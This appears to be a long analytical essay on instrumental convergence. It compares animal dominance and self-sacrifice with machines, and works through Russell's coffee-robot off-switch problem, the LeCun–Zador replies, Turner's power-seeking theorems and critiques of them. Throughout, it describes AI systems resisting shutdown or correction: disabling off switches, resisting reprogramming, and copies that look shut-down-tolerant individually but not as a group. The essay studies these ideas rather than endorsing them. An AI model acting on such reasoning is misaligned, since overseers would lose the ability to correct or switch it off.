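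Adults have to be especially careful when a child has just learned a new way to move. *Infant Drowning Prevention* notes that babies' control of their movements improves faster than their sense of which surfaces will support them, and water is a particular danger. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Adolph advises parents to pay special attention to newly emerging skills. Engineers who train a robot on wheels and then give it legs could face a similar problem, because what it learned about edges while rolling might not carry over to walking.

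## Animals that lack a drive or give it up

If self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, then it needs explaining why some intelligent animals don't seek power and why some animals give up their lives. In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, cited the orangutan as an intelligent animal that doesn't seek power, and argued from this that instrumental goals only weakly influence behavior.

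Yann LeCun debated Stuart Russell and others on Facebook about whether a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off. In the exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun claims that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He argues that otherwise one couldn't explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate.

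He leaves some steps out, but the argument seems to be that dominance would help an orangutan get what it wants, and that orangutans are clever enough to pursue it for that reason. They don't, because they are a solitary species and never evolved a drive to dominate. So a reason to do something must motivate an animal much less than an instinct does. If that is right, a robot with only an instrumental reason to protect itself would be much less dangerous than an animal with a survival instinct.

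### Orangutans and rank

Adult male orangutans do compete for females. Some grow large cheek pads called flanges and a throat sac for making loud calls, while others stay smaller and unflanged for years after they can breed. Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, describe flanged males as intolerant of each other and say they either keep apart or fight. Unflanged males who were with a female lost their place in 60 per cent of cases when another male approached. Flanged males lost theirs in 10 per cent of cases, and never to an unflanged male.

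These fights injure males. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues, 2023) reports that eight males grew flanges during the 15-year study, and that within a year all eight had injuries such as fresh facial scars or mutilated fingers. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that at another site, 81 per cent of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans.

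Orangutans' peaceful reputation is understandable, because flanged males seldom meet. Scott and colleagues recorded only six interactions between flanged males in 3,434 hours of watching them. Their ranges overlap, and Kralick (2026) notes in *No More Sneaking Around* that they don't necessarily defend territories, even though they can injure each other severely.

Females fit LeCun's argument better. *Possible Male Infanticide* reports 97 incidents of aggression between females in 7,041 follows, none involving physical contact. It also mentions a young female elsewhere who attacked an older one and killed her with a male's help, but such attacks are very rare. Females need food as much as males do and are presumably about as intelligent, so LeCun could restate his argument using only females.

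### When dominance does not pay

Even the restated argument has a gap. A female orangutan may leave her neighbours alone because she would gain nothing by dominating them. Suppose that driving a rival from a fruit tree would gain her 300 kilocalories, but the chase would burn 100 and carry a 1 per cent chance of a wound that would make her lose 30,000 in feeding. She would lose an average of 100 + 0.01 × 30,000 = 400 kilocalories, more than she would gain, so a perfectly rational orangutan would let the rival eat. Instrumental convergence doesn't require an agent to seize every advantage regardless of the energy and risk involved.

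The rewards of dominance vary from place to place. Scott and colleagues compared five sites where researchers had used genetic tests to identify fathers:

| Site | Conditions | Young fathered by flanged and unflanged males | Average share of the most successful male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabang Panti, Borneo | Wild | 5 and 0 | 33% |
| Kinabatangan, Borneo | Wild | 9 and 1 | 33% |
| Ketambe, Sumatra | Some former captives | 4 and 6 | 48% |
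| Camp Leakey, Borneo | Feeding station, some former captives | 10 and 3 | 57% |
| Sepilok, Borneo | Feeding station, some former captives | 4 and 1 | 57% |

Feeding stations may draw female orangutans together, which would make it easier for one male to keep the others away. In a wild Bornean forest, females are so scattered that no male can guard many of them. Van Noordwijk and colleagues likewise found that males' rank changed within short periods and predicted fatherhood poorly. But the samples are tiny, and the researchers at Sepilok tested only one flanged male.

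The pattern may differ in Sumatra. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* describes dominant males there who keep a fertile female almost to themselves for weeks. However, results from Ketambe show that unflanged males can still father many young.

The table shows what a male can gain from dominance, but not whether males fight more when they can gain more. Elephants provide evidence on that. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that started the debate, describes female Asian elephants as cooperative animals without clear hierarchies. Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, studied such females in southern India, on a grassland that appears each dry season when the water in a 1970s reservoir recedes. The grassland has more grass than the forest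 around it, and clans often clash there. An earlier study followed three clans in a neighbouring forest for three years and recorded only one clash.

Females of the same clan didn't quarrel more where the grass was patchier, one result that didn't fit the theory that food explains conflict. The comparison with the forest is also rough, because the two studies used different methods. But the same kind of animal does seem to compete more when it has more to gain.

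Elephants could behave this way without working out the value of a fight, because selection could have given them a rule such as "contest rich patches". To support LeCun's claim about reasoned subgoals, researchers would have to find an animal that understood how dominance would help it and still made little effort to dominate. Nobody in the debate offered evidence that orangutans understand this.

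People are an obvious counterexample to his general claim. A patient who sits still while a dentist drills overrides an innate aversion to pain in order to have healthy teeth later. Instrumental goals don't always lose to immediate urges, though they often do, as when someone breaks a diet.

### Dominance is not survival

Even if orangutans never fought over rank, that would be little evidence that they lack a drive for self-preservation, because staying out of a contest can be the safest thing to do. Unflanged males tend to avoid flanged ones, and van Noordwijk and colleagues suggest that males that grew flanges while still small would face attacks far more likely to kill them.

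The two drives can also conflict in the same animal. *Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant* (Laumer, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes Rakus, a male Sumatran orangutan who had recently grown flanges and seemed to be trying to become the dominant male in his area. He got a deep facial wound, probably in a fight. Three days later he chewed the leaves of a climbing plant that people in the region use as medicine, dabbed the juice on the wound for seven minutes and then covered it with the pulp. The wound closed within days. His bid for rank had put him in danger, and treating the wound probably reduced the harm.

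An agent can also harm others without wanting to dominate them. One commenter in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion of a later version of LeCun's argument, points out that people poison ants because the ants are in the kitchen, not because they have an instinct to do it.

### Intelligence and motive

Zador and LeCun's central claim, which is stronger than the orangutan example, is that intelligence doesn't supply goals. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and compare it to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. They think people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution.

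Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe first described a dominance hierarchy a century ago, in chickens (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022, *The centennial of the pecking order*). Researchers have since studied hierarchies in many other species, including mice and flies (*Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies*). Male *Anastatus disparis* wasps bite off each other's legs and often die of their injuries (*Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis*). Intelligence isn't necessary for a drive to dominate, and peaceful female orangutans suggest that it isn't sufficient either.

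Zador and LeCun concede in their essay that male elephants often fight for dominance and that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. They conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. That is reasonable for animals, but it undermines LeCun's use of orangutans in the debate, where he treated the whole species as lacking dominance behaviour.

Hossaini also argues that intelligence doesn't motivate anything by itself, which is compatible with the standard thesis. Zador and LeCun go further, arguing that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. This is a good reason not to expect an innate survival drive, but it doesn't rule out a drive learned in training or a subgoal the machine reaches by reasoning.

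LeCun later proposed that designers could build in the opposite drive. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes him as saying that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". This would help if designers knew how to do it reliably. But a critique of his proposed AI design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that some of the drives he wants to build in would make the system harder to control.

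### What the debate left out

Alex Turner was trying to prove a mathematical version of instrumental convergence when the debate took place. He later reviewed the debate and found both sides confused. He objected to the essay's subtitle, which says that AI didn't develop a survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. Even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, something else could produce one too.

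Turner's larger complaint was that nobody was arguing about how probable power-seeking was. Russell had described a situation in which disabling a human was the best way to get coffee, and Zador replied that this was unlikely to be the best solution in most situations. A single example can show that a goal sometimes rewards seeking power, but not how often goals do so. Turner thought they should have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about what objective the agent might have, and asked how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that an agent would learn to seek it.

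Like an argument from a single favourable example, the orangutan argument draws a conclusion about instrumental goals in general from one species in one kind of forest. Turner did credit the essay with a good question: why should an objective that people choose have to reward power-seeking at all?

He has since also criticised his own review for treating a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. He now considers this a serious mistake, since the two can differ. So even a proof that power-seeking earns the most reward wouldn't show what a trained machine will do.

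### Animals that die for reproduction

Orangutans raise the question of whether an animal can lack a drive that would be useful to it. Other animals have a drive to survive but give it up under certain conditions.

A worker honeybee's sting has barbs that catch in the skin of a mammal. When she pulls away, the sting tears out of her body along with some of her organs, and she soon dies. She usually flies away from a threat while collecting nectar, but is much more likely to attack near the hive, where her relatives are.

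The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour can evolve. An animal shares genes with its relatives, so a gene that makes it help them can spread even if helping costs the animal its life. This process is called kin selection. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours an act of help when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring that the helper loses, b is the number of extra offspring that the relatives gain, and r is how closely the helper is related to them. For full siblings in most animals, r is 0.5.

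Suppose an animal that would have had two more offspring dies while saving three full siblings, each of which goes on to have two. Then c is 2 and b is 6, so rb is 3 and a gene for the sacrifice tends to spread. If the animal saved only one sibling, rb would be 1 and the gene would tend to disappear.

Worker bees have very little to lose by this measure, because they hardly ever reproduce. Their relatedness to each other is often low, since a queen mates with many males and most of her daughters are half-sisters. But when c is close to zero, even a small benefit to the colony is enough for selection to favor self-sacrifice. The bee doesn't have to weigh the benefit against the loss, because it has evolved to respond to an intruder at the hive.

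Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, which can be explained without kin selection. They stop feeding on the way upriver and use their bodies' reserves for the journey and breeding. A hypothetical female could either lay 4,000 eggs and die, or lay 3,000 and save enough energy to have a 10 per cent chance of returning to lay another 3,000. Saving energy would give her an average of 3,300 eggs, so selection would favour laying 4,000 and dying. If her chance of returning were 50 per cent, the average would be 4,500 and selection would favour saving energy. Some Atlantic salmon do survive to spawn again, so death after spawning isn't inevitable for this kind of fish.

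The male Australian redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and she often eats him. In 1996 the biologist Maydianne Andrade reported that males who were eaten copulated for longer and fathered more of the eggs than males who survived. A male redback is unlikely to find a second mate, so he gives up little by dying. Female praying mantises also eat some of their mates, but the males often approach very cautiously, which suggests that they are trying to escape rather than sacrificing themselves.

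In all three cases, survival gives way when it stops helping the animal's genes to spread, much as male fruit flies ignore a looming shadow once they are mating. Selection favours survival only as far as it leads to reproduction, including reproduction by relatives, which is why a bee may die defending her hive. Animals therefore show how much survival is worth under natural selection, but they don't show that survival comes first for every agent.

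### Copies of a machine

Evolution puts reproduction ahead of survival in animals, but the order is reversed for a machine with an arbitrary goal. Survival is useful for most goals, although a guided missile does its job by exploding. Making copies is useful only under narrower conditions.

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to copy itself if its goal is for as many games as possible to be won, because every copy will win some. If its goal is to become world champion itself, a copy is a dangerous rival. If the copying goes wrong and produces a robot whose goals concern only draughts, the original has a new competitor for computers and electricity. Staying switched on helps the original in all three cases. Copying is less of a problem for an animal's genes, because selection favours the spread of the genes themselves, whatever the offspring wants.

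When copies of a machine share a goal, each one's survival matters less. If one robot can finish another's work, either can accept destruction whenever that helps the work more than it hurts it. This resembles Hamilton's rule with relatedness (r) equal to 1, but with progress towards the goal in place of offspring. Identical machines might therefore protect themselves as little as worker bees do, yet still be hard to get rid of as a group. An engineer who tested one machine by reaching for its off switch could see no resistance and wrongly conclude that the group would let people shut it down.

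Drives can appear before high intelligence in machines, as they did in animals, if selection acts on the machines. Selection can act on programs that copy themselves, for example, and it favours copying whether or not that serves a designer's goal.

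## A robot that must fetch coffee

Whether a bee, a mouse or a salmon protects itself depends on what helped its ancestors reproduce. In Stuart Russell's best-known example, a robot with no evolutionary history has one job, to fetch coffee. Russell argues that this job alone gives the robot a reason to stop people from switching it off.

The example began as a joke in slides for a talk, where Russell (2017) answered people who say that designers can simply leave out human goals such as self-preservation. He wrote that death isn't bad in itself, but it is "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". He turned the joke into a mathematical problem in a 2019 Facebook exchange with Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, which is reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability,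 "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button, and that this requires no hatred, emotion or survival instinct. The calculation is the same if the button only disconnects the off switch.

### Solving a small version

Russell's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of choice over time. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action, however the agent got there. For a robot that starts n steps from the coffee, the parts could be these:

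- The states record how far the robot still has to go and whether the off switch works. Two further states, "coffee fetched" and "robot off", end the process.
- The actions are to take a step or to press the button, which uses up the time of one step.
- While the switch works, the robot stays on through each step with probability p. Once it has pressed the button, it stays on for certain.
- The reward is 1 for fetching the coffee and 0 for everything else.

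The robot also has a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A coffee five steps away is worth 0.951 now if g is 0.99, but only 0.031 if g is 0.5.

A robot that walks straight to the coffee has to stay on for n steps and wait for n steps, so this plan is worth

(pg)^n.

If the robot presses the button first, it runs the risk only once but gets the coffee one step later. That plan is worth

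p × g^(n+1).

Dividing both values by p × g^n shows that pressing is better exactly when

g > p^(n−1).

The robot never gains by walking part of the way before pressing the button. Pressing takes one step whenever the robot does it, and the robot runs the risk until then.

Suppose that the robot stays on through each step with probability 0.95 and that g is 0.99.

| Steps to the coffee | Value of walking straight there | Value of pressing first | Pressing wins if g exceeds |
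|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.913 | 0.903 |
| 4 | 0.782 | 0.903 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.894 | 0.815 |

From five steps away, pressing the button improves the robot's prospects by more than a fifth. With one step left, the robot ignores the button whatever its discount factor, because it could fetch the coffee in the time it takes to press. A robot with a lower discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards, also ignores the button from further away. If the discount factor g is 0.8, walking straight to the coffee from five steps away is worth 0.254, while pressing the button first is worth 0.249.

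Russell's "however small" needs a qualification too. If the robot stays on through each step with probability 0.999, the threshold from five steps away rises to 0.996, so a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 doesn't press the button. It would have to be at least 12 steps away for a risk of one in a thousand per step to justify the delay. Russell's claim holds for every risk only if pressing the button has no downside, either because it works instantly or because the robot doesn't discount later rewards (g = 1) and has more than one step to go.

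Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar assumption in their mathematical model of resource-seeking. Their agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, so delay in itself does not lower it. They define a "cheap lunch" as a strategy that ties up some resources but causes no permanent loss of them, such as building solar panels that later return the energy used. They prove that an agent whose utility does not depend on some region of the universe loses nothing by using a cheap lunch there, as long as it uses only resources that its other plans leave free. The proof does not cover strategies that permanently lose resources.

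### What the robot has to know

The coffee problem takes very little computing. If the robot starts five steps from the coffee, it has a choice in ten states, with two possible actions in each. It can find the best policy by working backwards from the coffee with twenty short sums, which a programmable pocket calculator could do. If reasoning about one's own survival can be this easy, it does not require high intelligence.

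But the robot does need a correct model of its situation. Whoever writes the MDP tells the robot how likely the human is to intervene, that it can't fetch coffee while it is off, and what the button does. Without any one of these facts, the robot has no reason to press the button. For example, a robot whose model leaves out the human treats p as 1, so the threshold is 1 at every distance and it never presses. Similarly, an ordinary chess program has no reason to protect its plug, because it has no representation of the plug.

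In Scientific American, Russell says that humans do not build a drive for self-preservation into the machine. He is right about the drive, but in the toy problem humans do supply all the knowledge that the drive depends on. A robot in a real kitchen would have to get that knowledge from its designers or from experience, and being switched off tends to stop a robot from learning.

The coffee robot protects itself as a reasoned subgoal, which none of the experiments on bacteria, flies or mice could demonstrate. This self-protection is also fragile. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that such behaviour follows from the combination of goal, environment and available actions, so changing the environment changes the incentive. In the table, a robot that would have pressed the button leaves it alone when the coffee is moved just one step closer.

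### Replies from LeCun and Zador

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people would be clever enough to build superintelligent machines, yet would give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

He pointed out that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. The motive does end, because after the delivery the robot has no reward left to protect. But by then the robot may have disabled its off switch, and its reward gives it no reason to repair the switch.

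Many jobs also have no end. Suppose a machine serves one cup of coffee at every step while it stays on, again with p at 0.95 and g at 0.99. Leaving the button alone is worth pg/(1 − pg), or 15.8 cups. Pressing it first is worth pg × g/(1 − g), or 93.1 cups. So the machine presses the button, unlike the robot on a single errand, even though its next coffee is always one step away.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would add safeguards to the objective, just as carmakers fit brakes. The simplest safeguard here is a penalty for pressing the button. An immediate penalty of more than about 0.16 of a coffee is enough for the robot on a single errand, five steps away. For the machine that serves coffee indefinitely, the penalty has to exceed 77 cups, nearly 500 times as much. A designer who tested the penalty on short errands could therefore set it far too low for a permanent job. The penalty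 also covers only the button, so a robot might lock the kitchen door instead. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective.

LeCun accepted that designers would make mistakes and said they must be able to correct objectives quickly. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a bad effect and fixing it.

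Correction worked at Facebook because the company's software did nothing to prevent it. A robot that reasoned like Russell's might try to prevent correction, since being reprogrammed to fetch tea would stop it from fetching coffee just as being switched off would. The variable p can stand for either risk. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of such machines. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated much of the discussion, answered that machine-learned judges of this kind tend to be biased and that much more research was needed.

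Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots whose only purpose is to protect humans from other robots. To include this risk in the model, suppose that pressing the button provokes no reprisal with probability q, and that a reprisal means no coffee. From five steps away, pressing is then worth 0.894 × q, which is more than the 0.736 from walking only if q is above 0.823. A chance of reprisal of about 18 per cent is therefore enough to make walking the better choice.

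This works only if the robot expects the reprisal. A simple robot might model the off switch but not the police, and then it would press the button and people would easily defeat it. *AI Survival Stories* raises the opposite difficulty, that deterrence requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power, so humans might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He also insisted that disabling the human was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it. In his view, Zador was disputing that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador instead compared the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4. He said 642 and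 −638 are a solution, but not a natural or likely one.

Russell's example proves his point that a machine with no survival instinct can have a reason to protect itself. But small changes in the distance, the risk or the chance of reprisal are enough to reverse the robot's choice.

Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure of its objective. In a model from another set of his slides (Russell 2019), the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks a coffee is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because a doctor may have forbidden caffeine. Fetching the coffee at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows the answer and will stop the robot only when the coffee would do harm, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason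 to leave the off switch working.

This reason disappears if the robot is certain that the coffee is good, because waiting is then worth no more than acting, and worth less if the owner might switch it off by mistake. The remedy also requires more of the robot than the original problem did, since the robot has to represent its owner's wishes and its own ignorance of them. A machine that can reason only about coffee and switches couldn't use the remedy.

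Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could deal with objectives that don't match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

Late in the exchange, LeCun said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". This point matters more for simple agents, since a robot that had merely learned a route to the coffee machine would not calculate anything about its off switch. Russell's argument applies directly to a machine that plans, but how far it applies to one with a learned routine depends on what happened during training.

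### From one goal to most goals

Alex Turner found that the debate had not addressed how often objectives reward power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. Then they ask what an optimal policy, one that earns as much reward as possible, does for most reward functions.

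There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" here means most of the ways to shuffle any one function's rewards among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers, so survival is best twice as often as death. If staying alive led to a thousand possible outcomes instead of two, the ratio would be a thousand to one.

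Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average runs over possible reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1.

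Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off and can't leave that state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1), and empowerment would be log₂ k bits. Both rise with the number of options, but POWER measures how much the options would help an agent that had a goal.

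Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at any discount factor, but only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, which is a demanding requirement. Their more widely applicable result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because they tend not to end up in any one state, and an agent that is shut down stays in one state forever.

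An agent that maximises its average reward gives delayed rewards the same weight as immediate ones. Under that condition, Russell's robot presses the button however small the risk. At the other extreme, an agent with a discount factor of 0 values only the next state. Turner and colleagues note that if every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, such an agent is no more likely to enter a room with many options than a room with few.

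Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers don't pick rewards at random. They also say they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent takes power from others.

### Machines that optimise badly

We can infer little about simple agents from a theorem about perfect optimisers. Turner and Tadepalli replaced perfection with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or a dial. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it chooses death, a rearrangement of the setting makes it choose survival instead. They prove that such a procedure chooses survival at least as often as death across the rearrangements, and more often if there are several ways to retarget it. Their Pac-Man examples range from a perfect optimiser to a machine that ignores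 its setting.

| How the player chooses | Result | Retargetable from death to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with the highest utility | Survives under four of the six orders | Yes |
| Picks one of the three outcomes at random | Survives with probability 2/3 under every setting | Yes |
| Has a dial from 1 to 6 and picks death only at 1 | Survives at five of the six settings | Yes |
| Always picks death | Never survives | No |

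The random player needs no intelligence, so these theorems cover simple machines. But "tend to seek power" has a very weak meaning in them. The random player survives more often than not because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and it would not try to avoid a ghost that appeared in its path.

A thermostat resembles the player that always picks death, because no setting of its dial makes it protect itself. The theorems apply to a machine only if changing its goal can change how it responds to the threat.

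Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. They argue that more powerful training methods make an agent's behaviour depend more on its reward function, which makes the training process more retargetable and the tendency stronger. A weak learner may never leave the first room, whichever distant treasure its designers reward. If this argument is right, the theorems predict that self-preservation and resource-seeking become more common as machines become more capable. Simple agents could still have such drives, but the argument gives little reason to expect them.

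### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion even about very intelligent agents. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Each complete way the world could go gets a random value, independent of the others. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one would preserve her and the other would destroy her.

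He finds three biases when Sia has three or more options or makes a series of choices. She is somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, which agrees with Bostrom. She also favours acts that give her more choices later.

A game with ten prizes shows how the last of these biases works. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she waits.

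A preference for more choices can conflict with a preference for survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which carries a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, so, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play.

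He also separates what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, if Sia's only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would just keep you waiting. The same is true of the coffee robot with one step to go. A disabled switch would raise its prospects from 0.941 to 0.99, but disabling it isn't worth the extra step.

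In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In an MDP, an action promotes the robot's goal if it raises the expected discounted reward. Promotion is harder to define for an agent whose goals nobody has written down as a reward function.

Gallow's models have a serious gap, however, because they include no action that works like gaining a resource or improving a tool. For example, a machine might have a counter at zero and three moves. An ordinary move changes the counter by at most 1, so the machine can finish on any of 7 totals, from −3 to 3. If it spends its first move building a tool that lets each later move change the counter by up to 10, it can finish on any of 41 totals, from −20 to 20. If each total has a random value, the machine can reach the highest-valued total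 only by building the tool in 34 cases out of 41, or 83 per cent.

This is compatible with Gallow's theorem. The machine is equally likely to prefer adding 1 three times or building the tool and adding 10 twice, because each plan leads to a total with a random value. But instrumental convergence is about how many of the best plans include the tool, and most do.

Gallow replies that two of his biases conflict in examples like this. More plans include the tool, which favours building it, but new technology also tends to leave more to chance, which counts against it. He doesn't know which bias is stronger in general. The counterexample leaves nothing to chance, so only the bias towards building the tool applies.

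The disagreement also depends on what desires can be about. The machine with the counter cares only about the final total. Gallow wants to assume as little as possible about Sia, so he lets her care about every detail of how she reaches a result, and she might as easily hate building tools as like it. But human designers usually reward a few features of the result. An engineer who rewards a robot for fetching coffee rewards it just as much when the off switch is broken, unless he or she thinks to add a penalty. Gallow's result is a good reason to doubt claims about all possible goals, but Russell's robot has the kind of narrow goal that makes disabling a switch worthwhile.

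### Counting goals and predicting machines

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the method of counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad says that defenders of the theorems must then choose between two answers. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people can avoid the danger by offering it to them. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

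The second answer seems right, and it weakens the theorems. A modeller can describe a switched-off machine as one state or as a million, and the number of reward functions that favour shutdown changes with the description. This objection applies less to Russell's problem because it specifies a reward. Dividing the "off" state into a million states without coffee would not change the robot's choice.

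Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, regardless of what a shuffled version of them would favour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap these numbers doesn't show that he could easily have had the swapped values, because his upbringing made them unlikely. He expects that imperfect but reasonable training would similarly teach a superintelligent machine some morality.

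This defence is of little use for simple machines. A robot that can only compare routes to the coffee is incapable of moral learning, so its behaviour depends on the reward and the model its designers gave it. Thorstad's more general point still applies, because those designers don't choose the reward at random. Most of his paper also concerns a much stronger claim, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that most people pursue money but few would rob a bank for it. A robot that disconnects its off switch is some evidence that machines can protect themselves, but very little evidence that they would take over the world.

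Turner himself has since argued, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, against treating instrumental convergence as a fact about the world alone. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals and rules of thumb. He imagines himself in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The building prevents him from having both, but it doesn't determine which he will choose. In the coffee problem, the kitchen determines the distance, the risk and what the button does. The robot's psychology includes its reward, its discount factor and whether it compares plans at all.

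A commenter on the post replied that counting can still be a good first explanation. Suppose a sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. Anyone who closes it will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door quickly enough could do it, but we can explain an ordinary failure without mentioning such a device. The commenter left open whether AI is like the gas. Turner answered that it is still wrong to blame the set of possible programs and ignore how people pick one.

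Turner has the stronger argument about simple agents. Designers, training and natural selection favour some policies far more than others, whereas nothing sorts the particles in an ordinary container of gas. Counting possible goals therefore predicts little until we know which policies are favoured. An engineer doesn't need the count for a robot as simple as Russell's, because its program specifies the reward, the discount factor and the model of the kitchen.

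## Small agents trained by trial and error

Russell's coffee robot plans with a model of the kitchen that someone has given it, but many trained agents have no model of their surroundings. They try actions and form habits from the ones that earn more reward. In several experiments, such agents learned to disable an off switch, although they had no means of working out what it was for. Whether an agent learns this habit can depend on a single term in its learning formula.

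### Two ways to keep score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In a simple version, the agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry for its current state, but sometimes tries another at random.

Suppose it takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′. A method called Q-learning then corrects the entry like this:

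Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + g × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over all the actions a′ that the agent could take next, g is the discount factor, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses nearly the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + g × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Neither rule uses information from more than one step ahead, but over many runs the value of a reward spreads backwards through the table to the actions that lead to it.

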